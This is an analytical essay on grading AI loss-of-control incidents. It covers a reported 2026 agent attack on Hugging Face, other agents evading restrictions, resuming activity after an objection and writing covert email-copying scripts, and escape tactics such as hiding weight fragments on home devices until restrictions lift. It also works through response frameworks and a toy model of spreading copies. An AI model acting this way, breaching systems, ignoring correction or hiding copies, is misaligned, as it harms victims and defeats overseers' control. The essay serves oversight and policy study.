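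The rating also depends on how many of a level's conditions a rater requires. If one is enough, the AISI case reaches Level 4 because it shows three indicators, and the Hugging Face attack does because it involved harm and concealment. Even Anthropic's breaches might qualify, because code ran on 15 strangers' computers, which is arguably measurable harm. A literal reader could also rate the Hugging Face attack Level 5, since the agents pursued misaligned goals across several connected systems. That reading interprets "cascading" too broadly, but the text does not rule it out.

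If a rater instead requires every condition for a level, the incidents together still reach Level 3. They show a consistent pattern, which IST describes. In each case, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had a path to the internet. Two of the incidents involved more than one indicator. Earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same obstacle that the agents that attacked Hugging Face met, so the behaviour had also become more sophisticated.

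IST's best defence is that all the incidents came from hacking tests, so they might count as a single use case. That argument was reasonable on 6 August, when IST published its grade. It became much weaker in September, when the public learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal while researching medical spending.

Verma's question gives a lower maximum level than the list of conditions. Hugging Face contained the attack, a single volunteer or employee stopped the AISI agent's plan, and the malicious package was online for only an hour. None of these cases shows that people had lost the ability to intervene. Hugging Face's recovery is less clear, because rebuilding a third of its infrastructure might count as a "destructive measure". But security teams often wipe and rebuild machines after ordinary break-ins, so that reading would put many familiar cyberattacks past the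 threshold. Level 3 is the most defensible grade for both the Hugging Face attack and the summer of 2026 as a whole.

A warning level also doesn't show why an incident happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* points out that OpenAI's model reportedly found an unknown vulnerability, while Anthropic's models went through a gap that people had left open. The first suggests growing ability and the second human carelessness, so they call for different remedies.

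Experts disagree about how much we can infer about the future from the Hugging Face attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack, although it expects more capable agents to need better ones. Both views are compatible with Level 3, at which people can still intervene but have good reason to hurry.

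### What the scale is good for

The events before the Hugging Face attack are the strongest argument for grading behaviour before harm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. IST recounts an internal case in which a model spent about an hour getting past its restrictions to post its work publicly, against an explicit instruction. A harm scale would have given that case the lowest grade, but on IST's scale it was a documented indication. A few such cases together would have justified Level 2 or 3 before anyone outside the company was harmed.

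This does not prove that the scale would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI would still have had to notice the signs, record them and decide how to respond at each level. IST published the scale in February, months before these events, and left concrete measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

Security officials already know the method, which is a practical advantage. They are used to deciding in advance what to watch for, collecting reports, and changing their posture when enough signs appear. Verma argued in the Q&A that policymakers need to ask for critical information about loss of control but do not need to understand its technical details.

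IST's August analysis gives examples of such questions: who else was affected, what instructions the agents had received, how they collaborated, and what a standard disclosure should contain. An official with no technical training could ask a company these questions, and the answers would change the grade. If the instructions had encouraged the agents to attack outside systems, for example, the incident would be much weaker evidence of misaligned goals. For now the questions are probably more useful than the level, because two people can agree on the answers even when they disagree about whether the result is a 2 or a 4.

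### Dependence on disclosure

Any grade can reflect only what people have found and reported. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* says that Anthropic and Meta discovered breaches when they reviewed their security after the Hugging Face attack. Agents had already committed these breaches before the reviews, so the correct level had been higher than the public record suggested. IST notes that Hugging Face was an unusual victim because it uses AI in its own defences, and a less prepared organisation might never have noticed the attack.

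Companies therefore have some control over their own grades. A developer that reviews every run and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI systems can do. If detection gets worse while systems become more capable, the measured level could stay at 2 as the true level rises.

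New facts also arrive slowly. On 26 August, weeks after IST published its grades, Forlini (2026) was still reporting on what OpenAI had not disclosed, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research group that employs two of the three investigators, wants outsiders to find out after such incidents, among other things, whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. The first two answers would help decide between Levels 2 and 4, but METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

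The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six further instances of concerning behaviour and announced a new system for disclosing them. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust* describes an agent that agreed to stop its unauthorised activity when a researcher objected, then resumed contact with outside systems. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed in November that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

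IST's levels fit neither case well. The agent that resumed its activity ignored a correction, which would normally be a sign of Level 5. But it ignored only a spoken or written objection, the mildest correction available, and cutting its access might still work. The email scripts suggest an attempt at concealment, a condition for Level 4, but nothing left the system. A rater needs to record which corrective measure failed and how far the agent got.

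Mandatory reporting would reduce dependence on what companies choose to reveal. Hugging Face's chief executive has called for public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026). A commenter on the investigators' findings suggested that the law should require an outside investigation of any incident above a set severity. That would give the levels legal force, but also give companies a reason to argue for a lower level. Under the present wording, they could plausibly argue for Level 1 or 2 after almost any incident that began as a test.

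## What it means that a system cannot be safely restored

IST's line between Levels 3 and 4 does not specify what people would have to restore. At least four things could need restoring: the AI model, its deployment, the people or infrastructure it has harmed, and society's ability to correct course. Any one of these can be impossible to restore while the others are fine.

### Four things that people might need to restore

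The model is the trained program, stored as a file of weights. To restore it, someone has to replace or delete every copy that behaves badly. This can be impossible even when little is at stake. Suppose a company publishes a small translation model for anyone to download, then finds that it turns polite Korean into rude English, which has led to some embarrassing emails. The company can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the thousands of copies people have already downloaded.

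A deployment is a running model, including all its copies and the accounts, tools and computers they use. Restoring a deployment means finding and stopping everything that runs without permission. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agents start more agents on suppliers' computers. The retailer deletes every agent on its own list, but the agents missing from the list keep ordering goods in its name. The model may be sound, and the retailer can install a fresh copy at any time, but it cannot end the old deployment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a worse case, in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The organisation that first deployed them believes it has retired them and may still be held responsible for what they do, but nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere.

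An AI system that is easy to stop may still do irreversible harm to people and infrastructure. Suppose a fault in a hospital's AI system makes its infusion pumps give three patients fatal overdoses. A nurse switches the system off within a minute and the supplier finds and repairs the fault, which makes the model and its deployment safe again but cannot reverse the deaths. Damage to infrastructure can more often be repaired with enough money and time. For example, a utility can replace a burnt-out generator.

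Society's ability to correct course is the hardest of the four to observe, because people can lose it before any harm occurs. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to. He lists 15 ways they could lose that option, and considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The reversible ones include the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept international inspections. Those almost impossible to reverse include the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if nobody releases it.

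For example, a company might train such a model, never use it, and delete every copy. Nobody would be hurt, but rival governments would know that the model had existed, and the company could not prove that no copy survived. Society could therefore not rely on the deletion, even though it had succeeded. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments that had planned to limit AI by watching large data centres would now have to watch small ones as well.

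Barnett also puts continued progress in training methods in the almost impossible group, because people cannot unlearn a method. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years on the slow estimate and about 28 on the fast one. The range is so wide that a government could have many years left or hardly any.

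These ratings are one researcher's judgement and depend on the plan he has in mind. Barnett assumes that governments would restrain AI by banning training runs above a certain size, and he accepts that his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for less certainty. A country that relied on liability law could still sue a developer after losing track of the chips. "Almost impossible to reverse" therefore means that governments could no longer correct course through such a ban, which is probably the most reliable way, but they might still have others.

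It also matters whose control people are trying to restore. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, one group can control a situation while another does not. Hugging Face, for example, contained the July break-in and regained control of its systems before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents and learned that it had lost control.

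Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. If a country relies on AI to distribute food and the system fails, people may go hungry. Switching off the AI would not restore the food supply, because the country needs either a working system or people who remember how to distribute food.

### What safe restoration requires

Safely restoring a system means returning it to a state known to be safe, with evidence that the cause of the problem is gone. To do this, responders need a safe state to return to, the ability to reach every copy of the system, evidence about the cause, enough time, and essential services that keep working during the shutdown.

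People can recognise a safe state only if they have already decided what counts as safe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that engineers use for safety-critical systems. The method treats a system as a set of controllers that keep a process within stated limits, known as safety constraints. For an infusion pump, the limits could be a minimum and a maximum dose. Limits are much harder to write for a general-purpose agent, which may book flights in the morning and edit software in the afternoon.

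Reinstalling last month's version of a model may not help, because it could have the same flaw. Testing the old version first provides some evidence of whether it does, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests.

Responders also have to reach every copy, and even a very thorough search may miss some. Suppose there are 500 uncontrolled copies of a model and responders have a 99% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of finding all 500 is 0.7%, and on average they will miss five. If the number of copies doubles every two days, five copies will become 500 again in about 13 days.

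The AI system that caused an incident may survive even when nothing seems to be running. Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment, which stops the AI system from doing further damage, and threat neutralisation, which removes the threat. He argues that responders must finish neutralisation before they lift containment, because otherwise they will face the same threat again. In his example, an AI system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on many people's home devices. A small program monitors the news for signs that authorities are relaxing their restrictions, then reassembles the model.

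Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while responders check them. A long quiet period would be poor evidence that no hidden copy remains. If a copy had a 1% chance of becoming active on any given day, it would have a 74% chance of staying inactive for 30 days. A copy that waits for the restrictions to end would stay inactive for as long as they lasted. The surest method is to replace the affected computers and networks or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage had been close to existential.

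Accidents raise a different problem because there may be no faulty part to remove. Barrett and colleagues stress that a whole system can become dangerous even when every AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to. If two trading agents drive each other's prices down, reinstalling both will leave the cause in place until someone changes how they interact.

The time available to respond depends on the failure. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet set up backup copies, so it still depends on computers that responders can identify. Other failures may move too fast for people to decide anything. For those he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker should also disconnect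 the AI system if the breaker fails.

The response to an AI threat must not destroy what people are trying to save. Cutting power would stop an AI system in a data centre, but it would also stop life-support equipment, and days without digital networks could cut off supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore counts food reserves, medical supplies and backup power as part of preparing for a loss of control. These preparations also affect whether leaders will act in time, because officials will be slower to order a shutdown if they expect it to kill thousands of people.

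The Hugging Face attack met some of these conditions but not others. Hugging Face could rebuild its machines from a known state, and its service survived. But rebuilding them did not change the agents' tendency to ignore limits. Only OpenAI could change that, so Hugging Face's infrastructure could be safe again while the cause of the attack remained in OpenAI's model.

### Three accounts of regaining control

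In their report, Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses those words.

A case can meet one wording and not the other. If the only way to stop an AI system is to shut down a continent's power grid, the path is clear but "extremely costly". If an agent is running on a server nobody has located, there may be no clear path, but regaining control could be easy once someone finds the server. The newer wording is better for a severity scale because it does not treat temporary confusion as a disaster. Its weakness is that Bengio and colleagues do not specify what counts as "extremely costly", or for whom.

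The definition is also narrower than it seems. The AI system must be under *no one's* control, so a stolen model that obeys the thief does not qualify. The discussion covers AI systems that actively undermine control and excludes passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of a loss of control on this scale. They found that models had shown persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts to stop them, only in certain laboratory settings. For example, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Some of this evidence came from tests of older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, and the assessment predates the summer's break-ins. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites newer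 experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown. Even so, none of the summer's incidents met the definition, because people regained control within days at a cost that companies could bear.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, grades loss of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping both further damage by the AI system and damage already under way. The paper compares this to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. An event can therefore have low persistence and still leave permanent harm.

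The paper defines two degrees of loss of control above "Deviation", which covers mild events that are easy to stop. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The paper puts the economic threshold between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what other writers meant by loss of control, and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost.

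| Outcome of the scenario | Number | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | Bounded |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | Bounded |
| War | 1 | Bounded |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | Bounded |
| Economic disruption | 1 | Bounded |
| Human manipulation | 1 | Bounded |
| Human extinction | 4 | Strict |

In one of the Bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

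The costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of cheaper scenarios that the term does not cover smaller events. This is weak evidence about what the term should mean, because people who write about losing control of AI tend to imagine disasters, and 28 of the 40 scenarios were too vague to place.

A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes of the graph, severity and persistence, so each scenario has the same score on both. They argue that events which are harder to interrupt last longer and therefore cost more. That is often true, but expensive events need not be hard to interrupt. If trading agents caused a market crash that cost $30 billion but lasted only a minute, it would still rank as highly persistent.

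The two axes are still a good idea because they would separate the infusion pumps, which seriously harmed people but were easy to stop, from the translation model, which is harmless but impossible to recall. Raters would have to measure persistence separately, for instance by the number of hours or organisations needed to stop the harm. Apollo's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* calls the three degrees approximate and presents them as a vocabulary for policymakers.

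Gruetzemacher starts from the definition by Bengio and colleagues and asks what responders should do. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so the only useful work is prevention. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the response depends on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting people (adversarial) or control has failed for structural reasons (accidental). He then sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

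| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Against an adversarial system | For an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating the system | Automatic kill switches; steps that need a person's approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Cutting networks; denying it computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting national networks |
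| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Officials authorise each measure against an adversarial system and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. For an accident, the measures should be automatic and easy to reset. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic measures in Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people.

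The classes are more useful to an emergency planner than Apollo's degrees because each class includes actions to take. But an incident's class also depends on what the responding country is able to do. An escaped agent might need only a Class 1 response in a country that can isolate one part of its network, but would need Class 2 in a country that can only switch everything off. Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and the framework does not cover how responders would detect an incident or identify its type.

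The three accounts handle the earlier examples differently. Where a cell depends on missing facts, it states which ones.

| Example | Bengio and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model that nobody can recall | Not loss of control, because users direct their own copies | No clear place: trivial harm, but hard to stop | Outside the framework |
| Infusion pumps that killed three patients | Not loss of control, because a nurse stopped them | Deviation | Outside the framework |
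| Purchasing agents that nobody can find | Loss of control if stopping them is extremely costly | Deviation or Bounded, depending on the damage | Class 0 or 1, depending on how far they have spread |
| Deleted model that nobody can verify is gone | Not loss of control, because nothing is running | No place, because no harm has begun | No incident to manage |

None of the accounts has a grade for the deleted model, although Barnett considers that situation almost impossible to reverse. Gruetzemacher's "slow capture" comes closest to including society's ability to correct course. In slow capture, people gradually come to depend on AI and lose the skills and institutions they would need to take over again. Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual loss of human power because its effects are too uncertain to place on their graph.

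### Whether "impossible" describes the AI or the response

If a different response to the same AI system would change the outcome, then the impossibility of safe restoration depends at least partly on the response. Suppose an AI system takes over a fleet of autonomous robots. If the robots can run indefinitely without people, nobody may be able to stop them. But if their hardware requires a fresh cryptographic code every day from a human-controlled facility, people can stop them within a day by withholding the code, provided that the AI system cannot obtain or forge it.

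Gruetzemacher gives this kind of authorisation as an example of a measure that could move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". Another is to give every large power plant a physical shutdown switch that nobody can bypass through a computer network, and to require two people to authorise a restart. He argues that defenders who rely on physical and mathematical limits that also apply to a superintelligent system do not have to outsmart it.

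Some researchers assume that no response would work against an AI system far more capable than people. If they are right, "impossible" would mainly describe the AI's capabilities. Gruetzemacher's reply has an important gap, because his examples assume that systems secure today would also resist a superintelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could still try to persuade people to help it, and a two-person rule does little good if it persuades both people. Nobody has tested these measures against a superintelligence, so neither side has much evidence.

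Other outcomes are irreversible because of what was lost, whatever the AI can do. No response can bring back the infusion pumps' victims, and no government can make researchers forget a training method. Whether a running system can be safely restored depends on the AI, its surroundings and the people trying to stop it. Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude from research on global catastrophes that analysts need to consider the system in which an AI is deployed and people's capacity to intervene in it, as well as the AI itself.

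Officials may also call control impossible to regain when they mean that the only measure left would do more harm than they are willing to accept. Better preparation can change that judgement even if the AI stays the same. For example, a week without internet access does less harm in a country where hospitals and food suppliers can work offline.

A rating of "cannot be safely restored" should state what cannot be restored, which measures officials have tried or ruled out, and the date. For example, another government can check the claim that "on 3 May, nobody could stop the purchasing agents without disconnecting 40 suppliers." Even then, officials may not know whether they have passed the point of no return. Barnett warns that it may be difficult or impossible to tell when such a point will come, because people understand AI development poorly.

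### A toy model of uncontrolled copies

A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how a critical threshold depends on both the AI and the response.

Let N be the number of uncontrolled copies of an AI model. The copies multiply at a rate of g per day, and responders remove R copies a day. The change in N is

dN/dt = gN − R

New copies appear faster as N grows, but responders can remove only a fixed number each day. The two are equal when gN = R, which gives the critical threshold:

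N* = R / g

If there are fewer than N* copies, responders remove them faster than new ones appear, and the number falls to zero. If there are more, the number keeps growing despite the response.

Suppose the copies double every two days. The growth rate g is then ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.347 per day. If responders can remove 100 copies a day, the threshold N* is 100 / 0.347, or about 289 copies. If there is one copy at the start and no one responds, the number of copies reaches N* after ln(289) / 0.347 days, or about 16 days.

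The equation also shows what happens if the response starts near the threshold. If there are N₀ copies when it begins, the number t days later is

N(t) = N* + (N₀ − N*)e^(gt)

The distance from the threshold grows exponentially, so a small difference at the start soon becomes large.

| Copies when the response begins | Days since the first copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.3 | All gone in about 3 days |
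| 280 | 16.3 | All gone in about 10 days |
| 300 | 16.5 | About 655 copies after 10 days |

With the same AI and the same responders, a response that begins at 280 copies succeeds, while one that begins about five hours later, at 300 copies, fails. Nothing visible happens when the count passes 289, so an official watching it would have no reason to notice.

A larger response moves the threshold up, and so does anything that slows the copying. The table compares the two.

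| Copies double every | Copies removed a day | Critical threshold | Days to reach it from one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 | 289 | 16 |
| 2 days | 200 | 577 | 18 |
| 2 days | 1,000 | 2,885 | 23 |
| 4 days | 100 | 577 | 37 |

Doubling the removal rate doubles the threshold but gives responders only two more days, because the copies reach the new threshold after one more doubling. Halving the growth rate also doubles the threshold, but gives responders about 20 more days. In this model, measures that slow copying, such as stricter checks on who can rent computing power, give responders far more time than a larger removal team would.

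The model has a critical number because it assumes that responders remove a fixed number of copies a day. If they instead removed a fixed share r of all copies each day, the equation would be dN/dt = (g − r)N. The number of copies would then fall if r were larger than g and rise if it were smaller, whatever the starting number. An automatic update that reached most computers at once might remove a fixed share, while a team that has to investigate each machine would be closer to removing a fixed number.

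The model understates how hard it is to remove every copy. Responders in the model remove the last 100 copies as fast as the first 100, although the last ones are likely to be the best hidden. The model also omits dormant copies, and a single surviving copy could restart the growth.

It also assumes that the copies never change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how copies that are better at evading detection or earning money would outcompete the others. A long response would leave behind the copies that are hardest to remove. R would fall or g would rise, lowering the threshold, so an outbreak that started below it could end up above it.

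The model is too pessimistic in other respects. Copies need hardware, so they would never number 289 if they could reach only 250 suitable machines. Responders could also recruit help and improve their methods, which would raise R. A more realistic model would include delays in detection and the possibility that the AI system attacks the responders.

Finally, the model includes the number of copies but not what they do. Fifty copies that interfere with hospitals could be worse than 5,000 that send spam. The equation also covers only the deployment, so N can fall to zero even though patients have died, a power grid is in ruins, or governments no longer trust one another's promises to delete a model.

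## Why act before the critical threshold

In the toy model, a response that began five hours later failed, although nothing visible had changed in between. This is the basic case for acting before the critical threshold, which on IST's scale means acting at Level 3 instead of waiting for Level 4. The full argument has four premises:

1. People cannot undo some losses.
2. Delay can carry a system into such a loss.
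3. Information about the danger will improve.
4. Early action costs less than the loss it prevents.

If all four premises hold, officials should act while they are still unsure, and choose measures they can relax or tighten as they learn more. But each premise holds for only some AI incidents.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The first premise is true of almost anything. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also irreversible, but nobody thinks governments should take special precautions against it.

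Sunstein, a US legal scholar, replies that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean only large changes for the worse. He also finds two useful meanings of irreversibility. In economics, a decision is irreversible if it gives up the chance to choose differently later. In ethics, a loss is irreversible if what is lost is distinctive, such as a species, and no amount of money can replace it.

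The translation model from the previous section fails this test because its harm is trivial, even though nobody can recall the copies. The theft of a dangerous model meets the test in the economic sense because governments lose options. The deaths from the infusion pumps meet it in the ethical sense.

A harder problem is that acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is a country that burns less coal to limit climate change but relies more on nuclear power, which also has irreversible dangers. Similarly, if a regulator imposes a one-year delay on an AI system that diagnoses cancer, some patients whom it would have saved will die. Officials therefore have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses from each choice.

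### How far ahead of the threshold to act

Delay is most dangerous when the harm grows by itself. In the toy model, the critical threshold N* is 289 copies and the number of copies doubles every two days. Suppose that responders need five days after the trigger to confirm the report, get permission and reach the first machines. The number of copies grows 5.7-fold in that time, so the trigger has to be much lower than the threshold:

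latest trigger = N* × 2^(−delay / doubling time) = 289 × 2^(−5/2) ≈ 51 copies

If an official waits for 200 copies before acting, the response will fail. Although 200 is well below the critical threshold of 289, there will be about 1,130 copies by the time removals begin.

| Delay before removals begin | Latest trigger | Days since the first copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 copies | 16 |
| 1 day | 204 copies | 15 |
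| 5 days | 51 copies | 11 |
| 10 days | 9 copies | 6 |
| 16 days | 1 copy | Less than 1 |

If the delay is longer than about 16 days, no trigger is early enough, because the responders would have to start before the first copy escaped.

A good trigger would be lower still. If officials act at 50 copies, there will be 283 when removals begin, and clearing them will take another 11 days. If they act at 40, there will be 226, and clearing them will take four to five days. An error in the estimated growth rate matters even more. If the copies actually double every day, the threshold falls to 144 and the latest trigger falls to between four and five copies.

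*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises leaving a margin of safety for estimation errors. It also argues for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds before harm occurs.

Real delays can be far longer than five days. OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia. That delay seems to have done little damage because the agent was not spreading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that a system that does spread may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI systems can act faster than people can respond.

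The second premise is false when the harm cannot grow. If a company has already disconnected a faulty agent and kept its logs, investigators can spend a month looking for the cause without the harm growing.

### What waiting can teach

The third premise seems to conflict with the second, because if information will improve, officials have a reason to wait for it. Economists have worked out when waiting is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to log or preserve a redwood forest. A government can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but it cannot undo the logging. If the government expects to learn more about the forest's value, preserving it for now has an additional benefit, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* credits the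 idea jointly to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, another economist who published that year.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run its ports. The system would bring in $10 million in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that it works well and brings in another $20 million, and a 20% chance that it fails badly and costs $60 million. If the government waits a year, it gives up the first $10 million but learns which outcome to expect.

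| Choice | First year | If it works (80%) | If it fails (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, with no way to stop | 10 | 20 | −60 | 14 |
| Wait and learn | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Go ahead, with a way to stop | 10 | 20 | 0 | 26 |

An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare doing the project now with never doing it, find a gain of 14, and recommend going ahead. This leaves out the option of waiting, which is worth 16. The quasi-option value is the difference, 2.

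The last row matters more for AI policy. If the government can stop the system before it does damage, going ahead is worth 26 and it has no reason to wait. So the case for delay depends on whether a working off switch exists, and the government should be willing to spend up to $10 million on one rather than wait.

In this example, going ahead is better than waiting if the switch works more than one time in six. But if failure would cost $600 million instead of $60 million, the switch has to work more than 92% of the time. The worse the possible outcome, the more evidence a government needs that it can stop the system.

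Waiting is also worthless if nobody learns anything. A government that waits a year and still has to guess has an expected value of only 4, compared with 14 from going ahead at once. A safety test with no false alarms would have to catch more than 83% of bad systems to make waiting worthwhile, which may be hard with models that recognise tests. Some facts about an AI system may emerge only in real use, in which case a small trial that the government can end is better than a year of waiting.

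The same reasoning that supports delaying a launch to keep options open also supports containing a system quickly once it is spreading, because delay then destroys options. In climate policy, people have used option value to argue for both sides. Some want early emissions cuts because warming is hard to reverse, and others want to wait because money spent on cuts is hard to recover. The OECD recognises both kinds of irreversibility and notes that damage can build up while governments wait.

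Option value can also be small compared with more basic uncertainties. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In the port example, too, a modest change in one estimate reverses the decision. If the chance of failure is 10% instead of 20%, going ahead is worth 22 and waiting only 18.

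### When early action is worth its cost

A simple rule covers the fourth premise:

act if p × L > C

Here p is the probability of the loss if nobody acts, L is the amount of that loss that the action would avoid, and C is the cost of acting, including any harm it does. In the port example, waiting costs 10 and avoids a 20% chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 12, so waiting is the better choice under the rule, as it is in the table.

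IST claims that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, which is a good test of the rule. At five percent, an action is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss more than 20 times its cost.

The expected benefit of monitoring far exceeds its cost. The most expensive scenario that Stix and colleagues found in their review would cost $550 trillion. If a monitoring programme cost $100 million a year and prevented only one in ten such disasters, it would still avoid an expected loss of about $27.5 billion a year. This assumes that the five percent probability is spread evenly over a century, because IST does not give a period.

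An emergency shutdown is harder to justify. If it cost $5 trillion and the probability of the loss were still five percent, the loss it prevented would have to exceed $100 trillion. The very worst scenarios might involve losses that large, but most others would not. The shutdown would also have to work and come at the right time, since a five percent chance over a century does not justify shutting anything down today.

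IST's claim is meant only as an argument for attention, and it is therefore sound. The five percent figure hardly matters, because monitoring would still be worthwhile if the probability were 0.5 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the number as an illustration, not as an estimate.

The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but officials can often check the alarm first. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 million, the possible loss is $1 billion, and there is a 5% chance that the alarm is real. The rule favours an immediate shutdown because the expected loss is $50 million. But if one more day would show whether the alarm is real, the best choice depends on how likely a real threat is to cross the critical threshold that day. Officials should spend the day checking if that chance is below about 19%, and shut the system down at once if it is higher.

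Nobody knows these probabilities well. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast AI with aviation, where the US standard for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are far less reliable, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommends deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, then using that decision to help set limits on something easier to test, such as a model's abilities. It also recommends that risk estimates inform these limits but not determine them.

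Emergency planners could use the rule in the same way, by deciding beforehand which observations would justify which measures. An official who receives an alarm could then check a short list of facts instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

### If nobody knows where the threshold is

Planners can calculate a trigger of 51 copies only because the toy model has a known threshold. In a real incident, they would not know how many copies existed or how many copies responders could remove each day.

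Moderate uncertainty is a reason to act earlier. Suppose responders think they can remove between 50 and 200 copies a day. The threshold is then between 144 and 577 copies, and with a five-day delay the latest safe trigger is between 26 and 102 copies. Acting at 25 copies would be safe across the whole range. If responders can see only half of the copies, they should act when they have found 12.

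This reply becomes weaker as the range gets wider. If the threshold could be anywhere between three copies and 3,000, a safe trigger would be a single copy or less, and officials would have to treat every suspicious event as an emergency. They would do better to spend money on narrowing the range, for example by running exercises to measure how fast they can find and remove copies. They could also base the trigger on conduct, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server, which does not require knowing the total number of copies.

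### If control slips away gradually

Some losses of control might have no identifiable threshold. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system attacking or escaping. They reason that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, institutions can prosper without most people and have less reason to serve them.

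States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits could become less responsive for the same reason. Elections might continue and the economy might boom, so citizens' loss of influence would be easy to miss. They also argue that each change makes the next one easier, because companies can use economic power to influence politics and culture, and that the result could be effectively irreversible.

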